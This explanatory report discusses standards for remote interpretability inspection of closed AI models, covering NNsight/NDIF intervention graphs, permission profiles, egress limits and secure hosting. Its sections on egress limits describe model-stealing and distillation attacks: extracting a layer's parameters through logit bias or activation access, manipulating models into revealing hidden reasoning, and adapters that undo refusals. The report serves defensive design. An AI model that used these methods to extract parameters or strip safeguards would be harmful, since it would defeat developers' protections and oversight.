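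The request passes through six stages:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the name, shape and number format of its parts but contains no parameters.
2. She writes two instructions in Python, one to set the neurons and one to mark the model's output for return. NNsight records them without running the model. It can also rehearse the experiment on placeholders that have the right shapes but no values, which catches errors such as mismatched sizes.
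3. NNsight turns the recorded steps into an intervention graph, serialises it (writes it out as text, in a format called JSON) and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF queues the request and passes it to the model she named, which is already in memory. A very large model occupies many chips, each of which holds a slice of the parameters called a shard. Every shard receives the whole graph.
5. The shards run the model as usual until they reach a point that the graph refers to. There they assemble the full activation from their slices, carry out her operations on it, divide up the result and continue.
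6. The first shard collects the values she marked, and her computer fetches them when it receives notice that the job is complete. NDIF clears each other intermediate value once no remaining step needs it.

In simplified form, with the names changed for readability, the graph might look like this:

```json
{"model": "llama-3.1-8b", "prompt": "The truth is the",
 "steps": [
  {"id": "a", "op": "get",     "at": "layer16.neurons"},
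  {"id": "b", "op": "fill",    "on": "a", "token": "last",
                               "units": [394, 5490, 8929], "value": 10},
  {"id": "c", "op": "set",     "at": "layer16.neurons", "to": "b"},
  {"id": "d", "op": "get",     "at": "final_scores"},
  {"id": "e", "op": "highest", "on": "d", "token": "last"},
  {"id": "f", "op": "save",    "on": "e"}]}
```

Step *e* differs from the original, which returns the model's whole output and picks the highest-scoring token on the researcher's computer. Llama 3.1 scores roughly 128,000 candidate tokens at every position, so the output for even this short prompt contains more than 600,000 numbers. Picking the token on the host's side gives the same answer and returns only one number.

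### Reading, writing and the rule against cycles

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues treat a model's calculation as a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *V* is the set of values, *A* is the set of operations, and *E* is the set of arrows between them. Each arrow runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. The experiment is a second, smaller graph *C*′ with its own values *V*′ and operations *A*′.

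A getter is an arrow from *V* to *A*′, which passes one of the model's values to the experiment. A setter is an arrow from *V*′ to *A*, which passes a value from the experiment to the model in place of the one the model would have used. In the listing, steps *a* and *d* are getters and step *c* is a setter.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle. In the toy model of the first section, an activation of 5.5 led to a score of 2.2 for "Paris". If an experiment wrote that score back over the activation in the same run, each number would have to be calculated before the other, which is impossible.

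Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues express this as a condition on every pair of a getter and a setter. If the getter starts at value *v* and the setter ends at operation *a*, no path may lead from *a* to *v*. That wording is too strict for a standard to copy because, applied to a whole experiment, it would forbid the one above, which writes at layer 16 and then reads the output further along. That experiment is harmless because the value it writes, 10, does not depend on the output it reads. Forbidding cycles in the combined graph is enough, and a program can check for them quickly.

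An inspector can still use a value from a later layer to change an earlier one if she runs the model twice. NNsight lets her bundle several runs into one request, called a session, so that the second run can use the value from the first without the value leaving the host.

### Three requirements and the measured speed

The design must meet three requirements. Separation means the researcher's code is independent of the code that runs the model, so she doesn't need to know how the host has split the model across its chips. Expressiveness means she can write any experiment she could have run on her own hardware in PyTorch, the programming framework that NNsight extends. The 2024 version covered 217 basic PyTorch operations, along with gradients and training loops. Co-tenancy means many users can safely share one loaded model. In 2024, NDIF's users took turns on it, and combining several people's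 experiments in a single run was still a plan.

The case for separation rests on a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25 per cent. In 2019 and 2020 the median published open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that researchers use small models partly because of engineering barriers. That is plausible, but small models are also cheaper and easier to understand, and the survey can't separate these reasons.

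The team timed activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, like the swap between France and Italy in the first section. They ran one batch of 32 prompts through models from Meta's OPT family, first on a cluster node with four Nvidia H100 chips and then remotely through NDIF. Times are in seconds.

| Parameters | Cluster: loading | Cluster: experiment | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: experiment | Cluster total | NDIF total |
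|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.99 | 0.85 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 6.40 | 1.14 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 25.59 | 3.16 |

The paper reports that remote execution becomes faster at about 3 billion parameters, although the total time is already lower on NDIF at 1.3 billion. Both figures depend on counting the time to load the model. The experiment itself took longer on NDIF at every size, because the request and result have to cross a network.

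A researcher who loads a model once and runs many experiments would therefore finish sooner on her own cluster. For the 66-billion-parameter model, the cluster takes about 23.3 seconds longer to start but saves 0.85 seconds per experiment, so it overtakes NDIF after about 27 experiments. For Llama 3.1 70B, it does so after about 114. Both are small numbers for a serious project. NDIF's main advantage is that its users don't need four H100s, and an inspector couldn't load a closed model on her own cluster anyway.

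The comparison with Petals is more relevant to a standard. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' computers but runs the experiment on the researcher's own machine, so activations travel to her machine and the altered ones travel back. The two systems took about the same time to run a model normally. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it did the patching where the model was running and returned only a summary. The test network carried about 60 megabytes per second, and a faster one would narrow the gap.

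### What NDIF has not shown

In 2024, Bau described NDIF as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory services and expected its standards to become the basis for safety audits. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* still lists only open models, including Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, though they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the design. As of late 2026, no developer of closed models appears to have done so.

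Three features of the 2024 design would trouble a closed developer. The first is that NDIF has users work with a copy of the shared parameters. This prevents one user's changes from affecting the next user, but it doesn't keep the parameters secret, because the copy contains the same numbers as the original.

Controlling who can use which model is another weak point. NDIF left this to Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. Users had to download a model's outline from the site before sending a request, and the model's provider controlled the download. A closed model has no public outline, so its host would need to check each inspector's identity and rights itself.

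The outline also reveals the model's architecture. Developers may regard the number of layers, their width and how they connect as trade secrets. The minimum clause in the previous section gives some inspectors access to activations at every layer, which lets them count the layers and the numbers in each. A host that honours the clause cannot hide those figures from the inspector, but it can bind her to confidentiality and keep the computation between access points private. The standard should state plainly that these inspectors will learn the figures, or developers will discover this in negotiations and treat it as a reason to refuse.

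The objection that inspection would require a separate, slow version of the model has become weaker since 2024. Companies serve their models with software built for speed, and the paper listed vLLM, an open program of that type, among systems that offer only black-box access. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) record that by December 2025 NNsight could run experiments inside vLLM, including on models spread over several chips. That doesn't prove it would work with a closed company's private software.

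### A graph or a program

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2024) distinguished between a graph and arbitrary code. Anthropic, a closed developer, had already built an internal system called Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect a model on a remote cluster by attaching any code they like. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that this makes sharing a model unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, at considerable expense.

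NNsight has since moved closer to Garçon's approach. In version 0.5, which was in use by September 2025, and later versions, the library extracts the researcher's Python code, compiles it and runs it directly, according to NNsight's guide. The code pauses whenever it needs a value that the model has not yet produced. A January 2026 change (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026) let researchers send their own modules with a request and, according to the automated review attached to it, made NNsight send functions to the server as source code. Users can still write "ordinary Python" in version 0.8.4, from November 2026, according to NNsight's package page.

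The change made experiments easier to write. A researcher can now use a normal "if" statement that depends on an activation, and print values as she goes. But the host no longer receives a list of known operations. NDIF's technical manual provides for a whitelist of Python modules in remote runs, which controls which tools the code may load but does little to limit what it does with them. Anyone who proposes "the NDIF standard" therefore has to specify which version, because only the 2024 design gives the host a list of known operations, which is what matters most to a cautious host.

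There are at least four ways to send an experiment.

| Form | Example | What the host can check before the run | What the inspector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | A named component plus a ready-made operation, as in pyvene | Everything, because each choice is already on its list | Any experiment that isn't on the menu |
| Graph | NNsight in 2024 | Access points, operations, cycles, size of each result | Free use of conditions and loops |
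| Restricted language | RestrictedPython | Which features of the language the code uses | The features left out |
| Program | Garçon, NNsight since 0.5 | Its text, and the modules it loads | Very little |

pyvene's *NDIF Integration* shows how short a menu request can be. The user names one component of GPT-2 and chooses an operation that collects its activations. RestrictedPython, which the Software Sustainability Institute lists among the options for running strangers' code on a server, accepts only a subset of Python that the operator defines.

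Python's history shows the risk in the last two rows. The language once included two modules meant to confine untrusted code. Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* reports that both had known bugs and workarounds, and that Python's developers removed them in version 2.3 to avoid giving "a false sense of security". Also, no checker can determine for every possible program whether it will ever finish, but a graph always finishes if it has no loops or if its loops have a fixed maximum number of repetitions.

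A graph restricts the inspector less than it may seem. She can often replace a condition by calculating both outcomes and selecting one, and a format can include loops with a limit on the number of iterations. She can supply her own detector, such as a sparse autoencoder, as a file of numbers and a few matrix multiplications. An adaptive search is harder, because she would have to send several requests and use the data returned by each to choose the next test.

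If the experiment runs on an isolated machine with a tight egress limit, its format matters little for preventing theft. Checking the graph cannot replace that limit, because an inspector can extract parameters using only operations that any reasonable list would permit. In the toy unit that multiplied its two inputs by 0.5 and 2, overwriting the inputs with 1 and 0 makes the unit return 0.5, which is the parameter itself. The same trick works in the Llama example, where the neurons feed into a matrix multiplication. If the inspector sets one neuron to 1 and the rest to 0, the result of that multiplication is a list of 4,096 parameters. The host could close that access point, but doing so would also make the experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" impossible.

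A graph written for one host can run on another that uses different software, such as JAX instead of PyTorch, provided both implement the same operations. A reviewer can read the graph to see exactly what the experiment did. Because the placeholder rehearsal gives the shape of every result, the host can also calculate how much data a request would return before running it. These are better reasons than security for basing a common standard on graphs. Every host should have to accept graphs, while programs could remain an option for inspectors who have an isolated machine to themselves.

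### The fields a standard must fix

Two hosts can both accept graphs and still give different answers to the same request. The following fields need exact definitions.

| Field | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Access points | A common name for each place where an experiment can read or write, and the shape and type of the value found there |
| Operations | A numbered list with exact definitions, and a maximum number of repetitions for loops |
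| Model version | An identifier for the exact parameters, together with the tokeniser, the part that splits text into tokens |
| Numerical precision | The number format used in the calculation and in the returned values |
| Reproducibility | Random seeds, rules for batching prompts, and how far two runs may differ |
| Errors | A code and the step that failed, with no activation values in the message |
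| Logs | What the host records, for how long, and who may read it |
| Quotas | Computing time, memory, number of requests and size of uploads |

Component names need standardizing first because they currently vary by model. In NNsight, GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other even when the idea applies to both.

Differences in data types cause errors that are harder to notice. In NNsight's guide, the output of a GPT-2 layer is a bundle whose first item, `output[0]`, holds the activations for all the prompts. On the November 2026 package page, the output is the activations themselves, so `output[0]` holds only those for the first prompt. An older experiment that sets `output[0]` to zero to blank the layer for every prompt would, under the newer convention, blank it only for the first, without warning the researcher.

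Since version 0.5, NNsight has required experiments to read values in the order the model computes them, even when the readings are independent. Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 stalls or fails. A standard based on graphs avoids this problem because a graph imposes no order on independent readings.

A request that doesn't specify a model version should cause an error. NDIF's January 2026 notes describe a fix that makes two status functions treat an unspecified version as "main". That is convenient for a researcher who only wants to know whether a model is running, but an auditor has to prove later which parameters she tested, and a label like "main" can refer to different parameters over time.

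Precision affects results because computers round. In the common 16-bit format float16, 2048 + 1 comes out as 2048, because the next number available is 2050. So (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. A host that divides a model among eight chips may add numbers in a different order from one that uses four, and other users' prompts in the same batch can have a similar effect. Since it would be unrealistic to require identical digits from every host, the standard could publish reference experiments on an open-weight model, with a permitted margin for each result. A host would stay within those margins to show that it had implemented the interface correctly.

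Logs need two sets of rules because they keep a record and can also carry data out. A code example in the 2024 paper trains a small add-on to a model and prints the add-on's numbers to the log during training. An inspector could print activations the same way, so whatever she receives through logs and error messages has to count towards the egress limit.

### A sample permission profile

The host's software uses a permission profile to determine what a given inspector may do. The profile below is for an interpretability researcher working on a closed model and follows paragraphs 3 to 6 of the minimum clause. The drafters would set the figures in square brackets.

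```yaml
profile: interpretability, closed model
request_format: intervention graph
model:
  version: exact identifier required
  kept_available: [12] months
  disclosed_to_inspector: number of layers, widths, access points
read:
  activations: every layer
  word_scores: yes
  gradients: with respect to activations only
  parameters: no
write:
  activations: every layer, for the current run only
  parameters: no
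operations:
  allowed: standard list, loops of up to [1000] repetitions
  forbidden: files, network, other users' data
  inspector_uploads: detectors and data, up to [2] GB
  add_on_training: on request, add-on stays with the host
return:
  values: only those marked for saving
  limit: the host's egress limit
  counts_towards_limit: results, logs, error messages
  size_check: before the run
quotas:
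  chip_hours_per_week: [200]
  simultaneous_requests: [4]
errors: code and failed step, no values
records:
  host_keeps: graph, model version, size of results
  kept_for: [24] months
  readable_by: named security staff only
refusals: written reason within [2] working days
```

The profile includes the line on add-on training because a ban on changing parameters does not rule out fine-tuning. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show how to use NDIF to train a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices that adjusts a layer's output without changing the original parameters. Their example trains an adapter intended to make Llama 3.1 70B answer "Paris" to a blank prompt, then returns the adapter to the user. An adapter trained on other data might undo a model's refusals, and a profile that protected only the parameters would inadvertently allow this. Researchers have good uses for adapters, so the profile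 allows them on request but keeps them on the host's machines.

Developers will probably find it easier to accept the rule about who may read the records than to prove they follow it. A graph is easy to check because it is easy to read, but this also lets readers see what the inspector suspects. If she keeps testing the same few neurons with prompts about deception, the team that trained the model could work out her hypothesis and prepare a response, or change the next version before she publishes. An automatic checker can approve most requests without anyone seeing them. Whoever reviews the rest should not report to the team whose model she is inspecting, and a neutral host would be safer still.

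## Setting limits so that the parameters cannot be copied

An egress limit caps how much data an inspector may take out of the host's machines. How strict it must be depends on what the developer could lose. The worst loss is an exact copy of the parameters, because a thief could then run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Partial knowledge, such as the width of the model's layers or the parameters of one layer, reveals some of the developer's engineering and may help a later attack, but it is not enough to run the model. A competitor might also imitate the model by training another one on its answers, which is called distillation.

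These losses take very different amounts of data. A copy of a trillion-parameter model fills hundreds of gigabytes, while the model's width is a single number. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 4 gigabytes, at about four bytes per token. An imitator uses these answers to adjust her own model's parameters, so she doesn't need the original's. A limit that makes copying hopeless may therefore do nothing to prevent imitation. Hurel and colleagues list both under "Model Theft". A standard should define them separately, or a host could present its egress limit as protection against both.

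### How long a copy would take

Bau argued for limits on outgoing data (egress limits) in a footnote to his 2024 memo. He wrote that a host can keep its bandwidth so small relative to the model's size that a thief would need the combined bandwidth of all users "for many months or years" to copy the parameters, which a vigilant host would notice.

He gave no figures, so this example uses the model in the memo's diagram, which has one trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they fill 2 terabytes. If each account may download 1 gigabyte a day, copying the parameters takes 2,000 account-days, such as one account for 2,000 days or 2,000 accounts for one day. With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, it takes 200,000 account-days.

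A thief can speed this up by using more accounts and by compressing the parameters before transferring them. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts the total to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The bottom row of the table uses 24,000 accounts because Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports roughly that many fraudulent accounts in three campaigns against its Claude models.

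| Colluding accounts | 1 GB a day, 16-bit copy | 1 GB a day, 4-bit copy | 10 MB a day, 16-bit copy | 10 MB a day, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 1.4 years | 548 years | 137 years |
| 100 | 20 days | 5 days | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 12 hours | 200 days | 50 days |
| 24,000 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 8 days | 2 days |

Bau's claim holds only for a small service with a tight limit. If a thousand users can each download 10 megabytes a day, a full copy takes many months, though a compressed one takes less than two months. If they can each download 1 gigabyte a day, a full copy takes a weekend.

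A limit per account guarantees protection only if the host knows how many accounts each person controls. A cap on everything that leaves the machines avoids that problem. To make a 4-bit copy take a year, the host has to hold its total outflow to about 1.4 gigabytes a day. No commercial service could operate under that cap, because ten million customers who each receive 100 kilobytes of text a day together receive a terabyte. Inspections therefore need their own machines with their own connection to the outside.

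At least one developer has accepted the principle. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its parameters. Such controls work because the parameters are so large that copying them at a limited rate is slow. They protect smaller models less: a model with 100 billion parameters takes 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so copying it would take a tenth of the times in the table. A cap on the rate also only delays theft, which helps little if nobody is monitoring. A cap on the total data sent out during each inspection is safer, because a thief can't get around it by waiting.

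### What the limit costs an honest inspector

Suppose a layer of the model produces a vector of 16,384 activations per token. At 16 bits per activation, each vector takes up about 33 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 megabytes a day would let an inspector take away about 300 vectors. That would cover one layer for a 300-token passage or, if the model has 100 layers, every layer for three tokens.

How much this limit hinders her work depends on where she does it. To train a probe that detects deception, she might need activations from 10,000 examples. Those come to 328 megabytes, which would use up 33 days of her download allowance. If she trains the probe on the host's machines, she only needs to download one 33-kilobyte vector and a threshold.

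Bau's footnote also says that users can do "the full range of legitimate work" with minimal downloads. That is fair for probes and activation patching, but less so for larger tools. A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features for this layer consists mainly of two tables of 100,000 × 16,384 numbers, which together take up 6.6 gigabytes. Downloading it at 10 megabytes a day would take almost two years. It therefore has to stay with the host, and the inspector loses it when her access ends unless the standard requires the host to keep it for her.

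The limit hinders exploration most. A researcher who scrolls through raw activations sometimes notices a pattern she had no reason to look for, whereas a summary contains only what she thought to ask for. Letting her view the host's screen remotely would not solve this, because a video feed also carries data out. At 1 megabit per second, it carries 3.6 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, 360 times the limit. She would have to browse in a room on the host's premises, or the feed would have to count towards the limit.

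### How outputs give away a layer

A linear layer multiplies a list of *n* input numbers, *x*, by a table of parameters, *W*, to give the output *y = Wx*. Each output number is a sum of the inputs weighted by *n* unknown parameters. Each input-output pair gives one equation for those parameters, so *n* pairs with linearly independent inputs are enough to determine them. If the columns of *X* are these inputs and the columns of *Y* are the corresponding outputs, then *W = YX*⁻¹. The toy unit in the first section, with two multipliers and two observations, was the case *n* = 2.

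*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes using a version of this on commercial services. The researchers targeted the last layer, which turns *h* activations into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. There may be 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand activations, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts are sent. The team collected more than *h* lists and counted the directions, which gave *h*, the model's width. The same lists gave the layer's parameters up to an unknown *h* × *h* mixing matrix.

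OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. The team kept one token as a reference, used a large bias to push four others into the top five, read their scores relative to the reference, and repeated this with the next four.

The team copied the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of babbage for $12, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. It also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. It estimated that copying their last layers would cost up to $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths, and the team deleted the data afterwards.

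OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do so. Removing the bias option would work, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as constraining what a model writes. Forbidding requests that combine bias with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive, and customers could still use each feature separately. A host could also add small random dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

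Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past that one layer, because non-linear steps separate it from the rest. The access that the minimum clause gives interpretability researchers would provide a way, because an inspector who can set the activations entering a layer and read those leaving it can work out each layer's parameters separately. The interface removes an obstacle that has protected closed models so far, so the egress limit has to protect them instead.

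A byte limit works against any method of this kind, because a message of *B* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> possibilities. An inspector who takes out *B* bits therefore can't learn more than *B* bits about the parameters, whatever experiment she runs. A layer of 16,384 by 16,384 has 268 million parameters, which take 537 megabytes at 16 bits. Solving for them takes 16,384 outputs of 33 kilobytes each, which is also 537 megabytes. She can solve for them on the host's machines and round the answer to 4 bits, but the layer, which is about 0.03 per cent of the model, still takes 134 megabytes, or 13 days at 10 megabytes a day.

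The bound doesn't measure how useful those bits are. The model's width, for example, fits into two bytes, and interpretability researchers get it anyway under the minimum clause.

### Imitation from ordinary answers

Anthropic attributed the three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek's campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot's over 3.4 million and MiniMax's over 13 million. The campaigns used 24,000 accounts, which averaged about 670 exchanges each. If an average answer took 4 kilobytes, the average account received 2.7 megabytes over the whole campaign. It would have stayed under a daily limit of 10 megabytes even if it had collected everything in one day. All the answers together would come to about 64 gigabytes, or 3 per cent of the size of the 2-terabyte model.

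Detection is hard for similar reasons. Resellers ran the accounts in large networks. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These attributions come from one company, Anthropic, which uses them in the same post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three accused companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Other developers have reported similar activity, including Google, which described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

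NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Some of its details call for caution. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the allegations. It seems fairly safe to conclude that large-scale querying took place, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

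Distillers have also changed their methods. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces and now combined synthetic training data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. But traces are still a target. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active from early July 2026, that extracted models' hidden reasoning by manipulating them into reproducing it for users, not by breaking into a database.

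OpenAI hides those traces because they can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them valuable training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. This was an internal test, and attackers using other methods may succeed more often against the new safeguards.

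The minimum clause would give inspectors the traces that OpenAI is working to protect. It should still include them, because a capability tester needs them to tell a failure from a refusal. Someone with thousands of fake accounts gains almost nothing by posing as an inspector to collect a few thousand more ordinary answers, but gains more from what the public service withholds, such as traces, log-probabilities and answers from a version without refusal training. The limits should therefore include a separate allowance for this withheld material.

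Limits on accounts also cannot prevent the later sale of conversation logs. Tom's Hardware notes that foreign buyers have acquired logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts. An inspector's archive of transcripts would be more valuable to such buyers than most logs.

### What each control costs

The simplest control is to offer no function that returns parameters. Researchers then cannot analyse the parameters directly, for example by comparing two versions of a model layer by layer, though the host could run the comparison and return the result. This control protects little on its own, because a researcher can still make a layer output its own parameters.

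Returning summaries instead of activations protects the parameters much better, but it limits exploration, as described above. Summaries still need a fixed format, because thirty-two results at 32 bits each can hold 128 bytes of any data, including parameters. An inspector rarely needs more than three or four digits of each result, so the format can limit precision.

Rounding loses little accuracy if the host does it last. Suppose the inspector wants the probability that the model would write a particular dangerous answer of 200 tokens, which means adding up 200 log-probabilities. If the host rounds each one to the nearest 0.1, the errors typically add up to about 0.4, which puts the probability off by a factor of 1.5. If the host adds them up first and rounds only the total, the probability is off by at most about 5 per cent, and the host releases one number instead of 200. Capability testers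 could have this function without any option to bias tokens, which would also block the 2024 attack in its original form.

Adding noise to the results is a worse option. Carlini and colleagues thought that enough noise would stop their attack but might make the model less useful. Interpretability often depends on small differences between two runs. If the host adds noise of typical size 0.1 to every result and the true difference is 0.02, the inspector must average about 200 repeats of each run to detect it. An attacker can average the noise away in the same way. The host can prevent this by giving identical requests identical noise, but then the inspector can't average it away either.

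Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy, which adds noise calibrated so that results reveal almost nothing about any one record. This method is suited to protecting people whose data went into training, but it isn't designed to protect the parameters, which affect every result.

A limit on the number of queries can make some tests impossible. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, an inspector needs about 30,000 answers. At 4 kilobytes each, exporting them would take 120 megabytes, or 12 days' export allowance. If an automatic grader on the host's machines reads the answers and exports only a one-byte verdict on each, the total falls to 30 kilobytes. The standard should therefore allow many queries but strictly limit the amount of text exported.

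All these limits fail if a thief can open many accounts, so the host has to add up usage across them. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that pooling every customer's queries creates a serious privacy risk. Pooling inspectors' usage is easier because there are few of them and the host has already checked who they are, but one inspector's heavy use then leaves less for the others. The three agencies also recommend that companies compare activity with one another, since distillers spread their requests over several providers. For inspectors, companies should share only totals, because otherwise each developer would learn what the inspectors are looking for in its rivals' models.

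Reviewing outputs before release catches mistakes and crude theft. A reviewer can check whether a file's size and format fit its stated purpose, but she can't recognise parameters hidden in plausible results, so the byte limit is still needed. Review also causes delay and could let the host hold back embarrassing findings, so the reviewer should not assess the conclusions.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts ban "distillation-style" data logging during an evaluation. The intention is reasonable, but saving 5,000 transcripts as evidence looks the same as logging them for distillation. A clearer rule would forbid an inspector to train a model on the transcripts for use outside the inspection, and limit how many transcripts she may take away.

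A host should not alter a model's responses to an inspector, although the agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An inspector may well send thousands of repetitive prompts, which could look like distillation, and altered responses would make her results worthless without her knowing. A host that suspects her should be free to suspend the session, but it should have to tell her.

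### A budget for one inspection

Suppose an inspector spends 20 business days searching a trillion-parameter model for a hidden objective. An allowance of 10 megabytes a day lets her take away 200 megabytes in total. The host lets her use this total unevenly, up to 40 megabytes on any one day, so that she can take little in the first week and more in the last.

| Item | Amount | Size of each | Total |
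|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 200 | 33 kB | 6.6 MB |
| Raw activation vectors, for checking and debugging | 2,000 | 33 kB | 65.5 MB |
| Numerical results of experiments | 100,000 | 4 bytes | 0.4 MB |
| Automatic verdicts on answers | 30,000 | 1 byte | 0.03 MB |
| Answers, without reasoning | 5,000 | 4 kB | 20 MB |
| Reasoning traces | 500 | 16 kB | 8 MB |
| Logs and error messages | | | 10 MB |
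| Charts and notes | | | 10 MB |
| Reserve, released on request | | | 79.5 MB |
| **Total** | | | **200 MB** |

The list covers only what leaves the host's machines. She can run far more than this on those machines, where the grader may read every trace the model produces.

The budget leaves a wide margin against copying the whole model. It equals 0.04 per cent of a 4-bit copy, so a thief would need the full budget from each of 2,500 inspections. It does not fully protect a single layer, because the 134 megabytes of a compressed 16,384-by-16,384 layer fit within the total. If the host enforces each line of the budget separately, the lines for probes, vectors and results could hold only about half of that layer. A developer who can't accept this risk would have to negotiate over the raw vectors, which are the largest item apart from the reserve and the most useful for catching errors.

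The probes need a maximum size as well as a maximum number. Otherwise an inspector could train a small imitation of the model on the host's machines and export it as a "detector", since 200 megabytes can hold 400 million parameters at 4 bits each.

Imitation from text is the hardest loss to judge. The 5,000 answers are about a thirtieth of the smallest campaign that Anthropic reported, and a competitor could buy similar ones from the public service. A competitor can't buy the 500 traces, though, and the evidence so far doesn't establish how few would be useful. Drafters will probably argue about the limit on traces more than any other.

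The standard also needs a cap on the total data released across all inspections of the same model. A cap of one per cent of the 4-bit copy would allow 5 gigabytes, enough for 25 inspections of this size. That percentage is a guess at what is safe, and drafters might reasonably choose another. The host should publish how much of the allowance remains, so that it can't turn away the next inspector by falsely claiming that it has run out.

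## Securing the machines and proving which model runs on them

An intruder who takes over the machine that enforces an egress limit can ignore the limit. The inspector sees only what the machine sends back, and she can't tell from that alone whether it ran the model she came to inspect or whether somebody copied her tests. How much each side has to take on trust depends largely on where the inspection happens.

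### Four places to hold an inspection

| Place | What the inspector takes on trust | What the developer takes on trust | Attacks that remain | Work that becomes impossible or much harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | That the developer runs the right model and keeps no copy of her tests | That she guards her login | Stolen logins, a swapped model | Tests the developer must not see |
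| Supervised room on the developer's premises | The same | That supervision stops her from carrying data out | Dishonest insiders, smuggled devices, a swapped model | Tests the developer must not see, long projects by scattered teams |
| Neutral host | The host, and that the developer delivers the right model | The host, which holds a full copy of the parameters | Break-ins at a second site, dishonest staff there | Tests of the complete product, unless the developer also hands over its filters and serving software |
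| Trusted execution environment | The chipmaker and the software inside | The same | Flaws in the chip or software, physical attacks | Detailed performance analysis, use of code that one side refuses to show |

Using the developer's own service is the cheapest option and creates no new copy of the parameters to steal. Its weak point is often the inspector. Several scenarios that Tlaie and Farrell list for remote evaluations start on the inspector's side, for instance when an inspector falls for a phishing message or leaves credentials in an unsecured file store.

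Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site inspection because the developer keeps full control over access. But they call it unfeasible for now, since AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments would suspect foreign inspectors of espionage. That objection applies to compulsory inspections across borders and has little force when an American auditor visits an American company. Working in a room at the developer's site also lets the auditor scroll through raw activations that the egress limit would keep her from downloading, but she has to bring her tests into the building.

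If a neutral host runs the model, the developer no longer controls the evidence, but thieves have a second site to attack. If the yearly chance of a theft is 1 per cent at the developer's site and 3 per cent at the host's, the yearly chance of losing the model rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. NDIF avoids this problem only because the models it shares among its users are already public.

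A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can be set up in any of the other three places. It is meant to protect the parameters and the tests even from the people who run the machine, but whether it does depends on attestation.

### From measuring the software to releasing the key

The maker of a chip with enclaves burns a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from that number, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Attestation also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a fixed formula computes from files. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long whether the file holds one page of text or 2 terabytes of parameters, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash.

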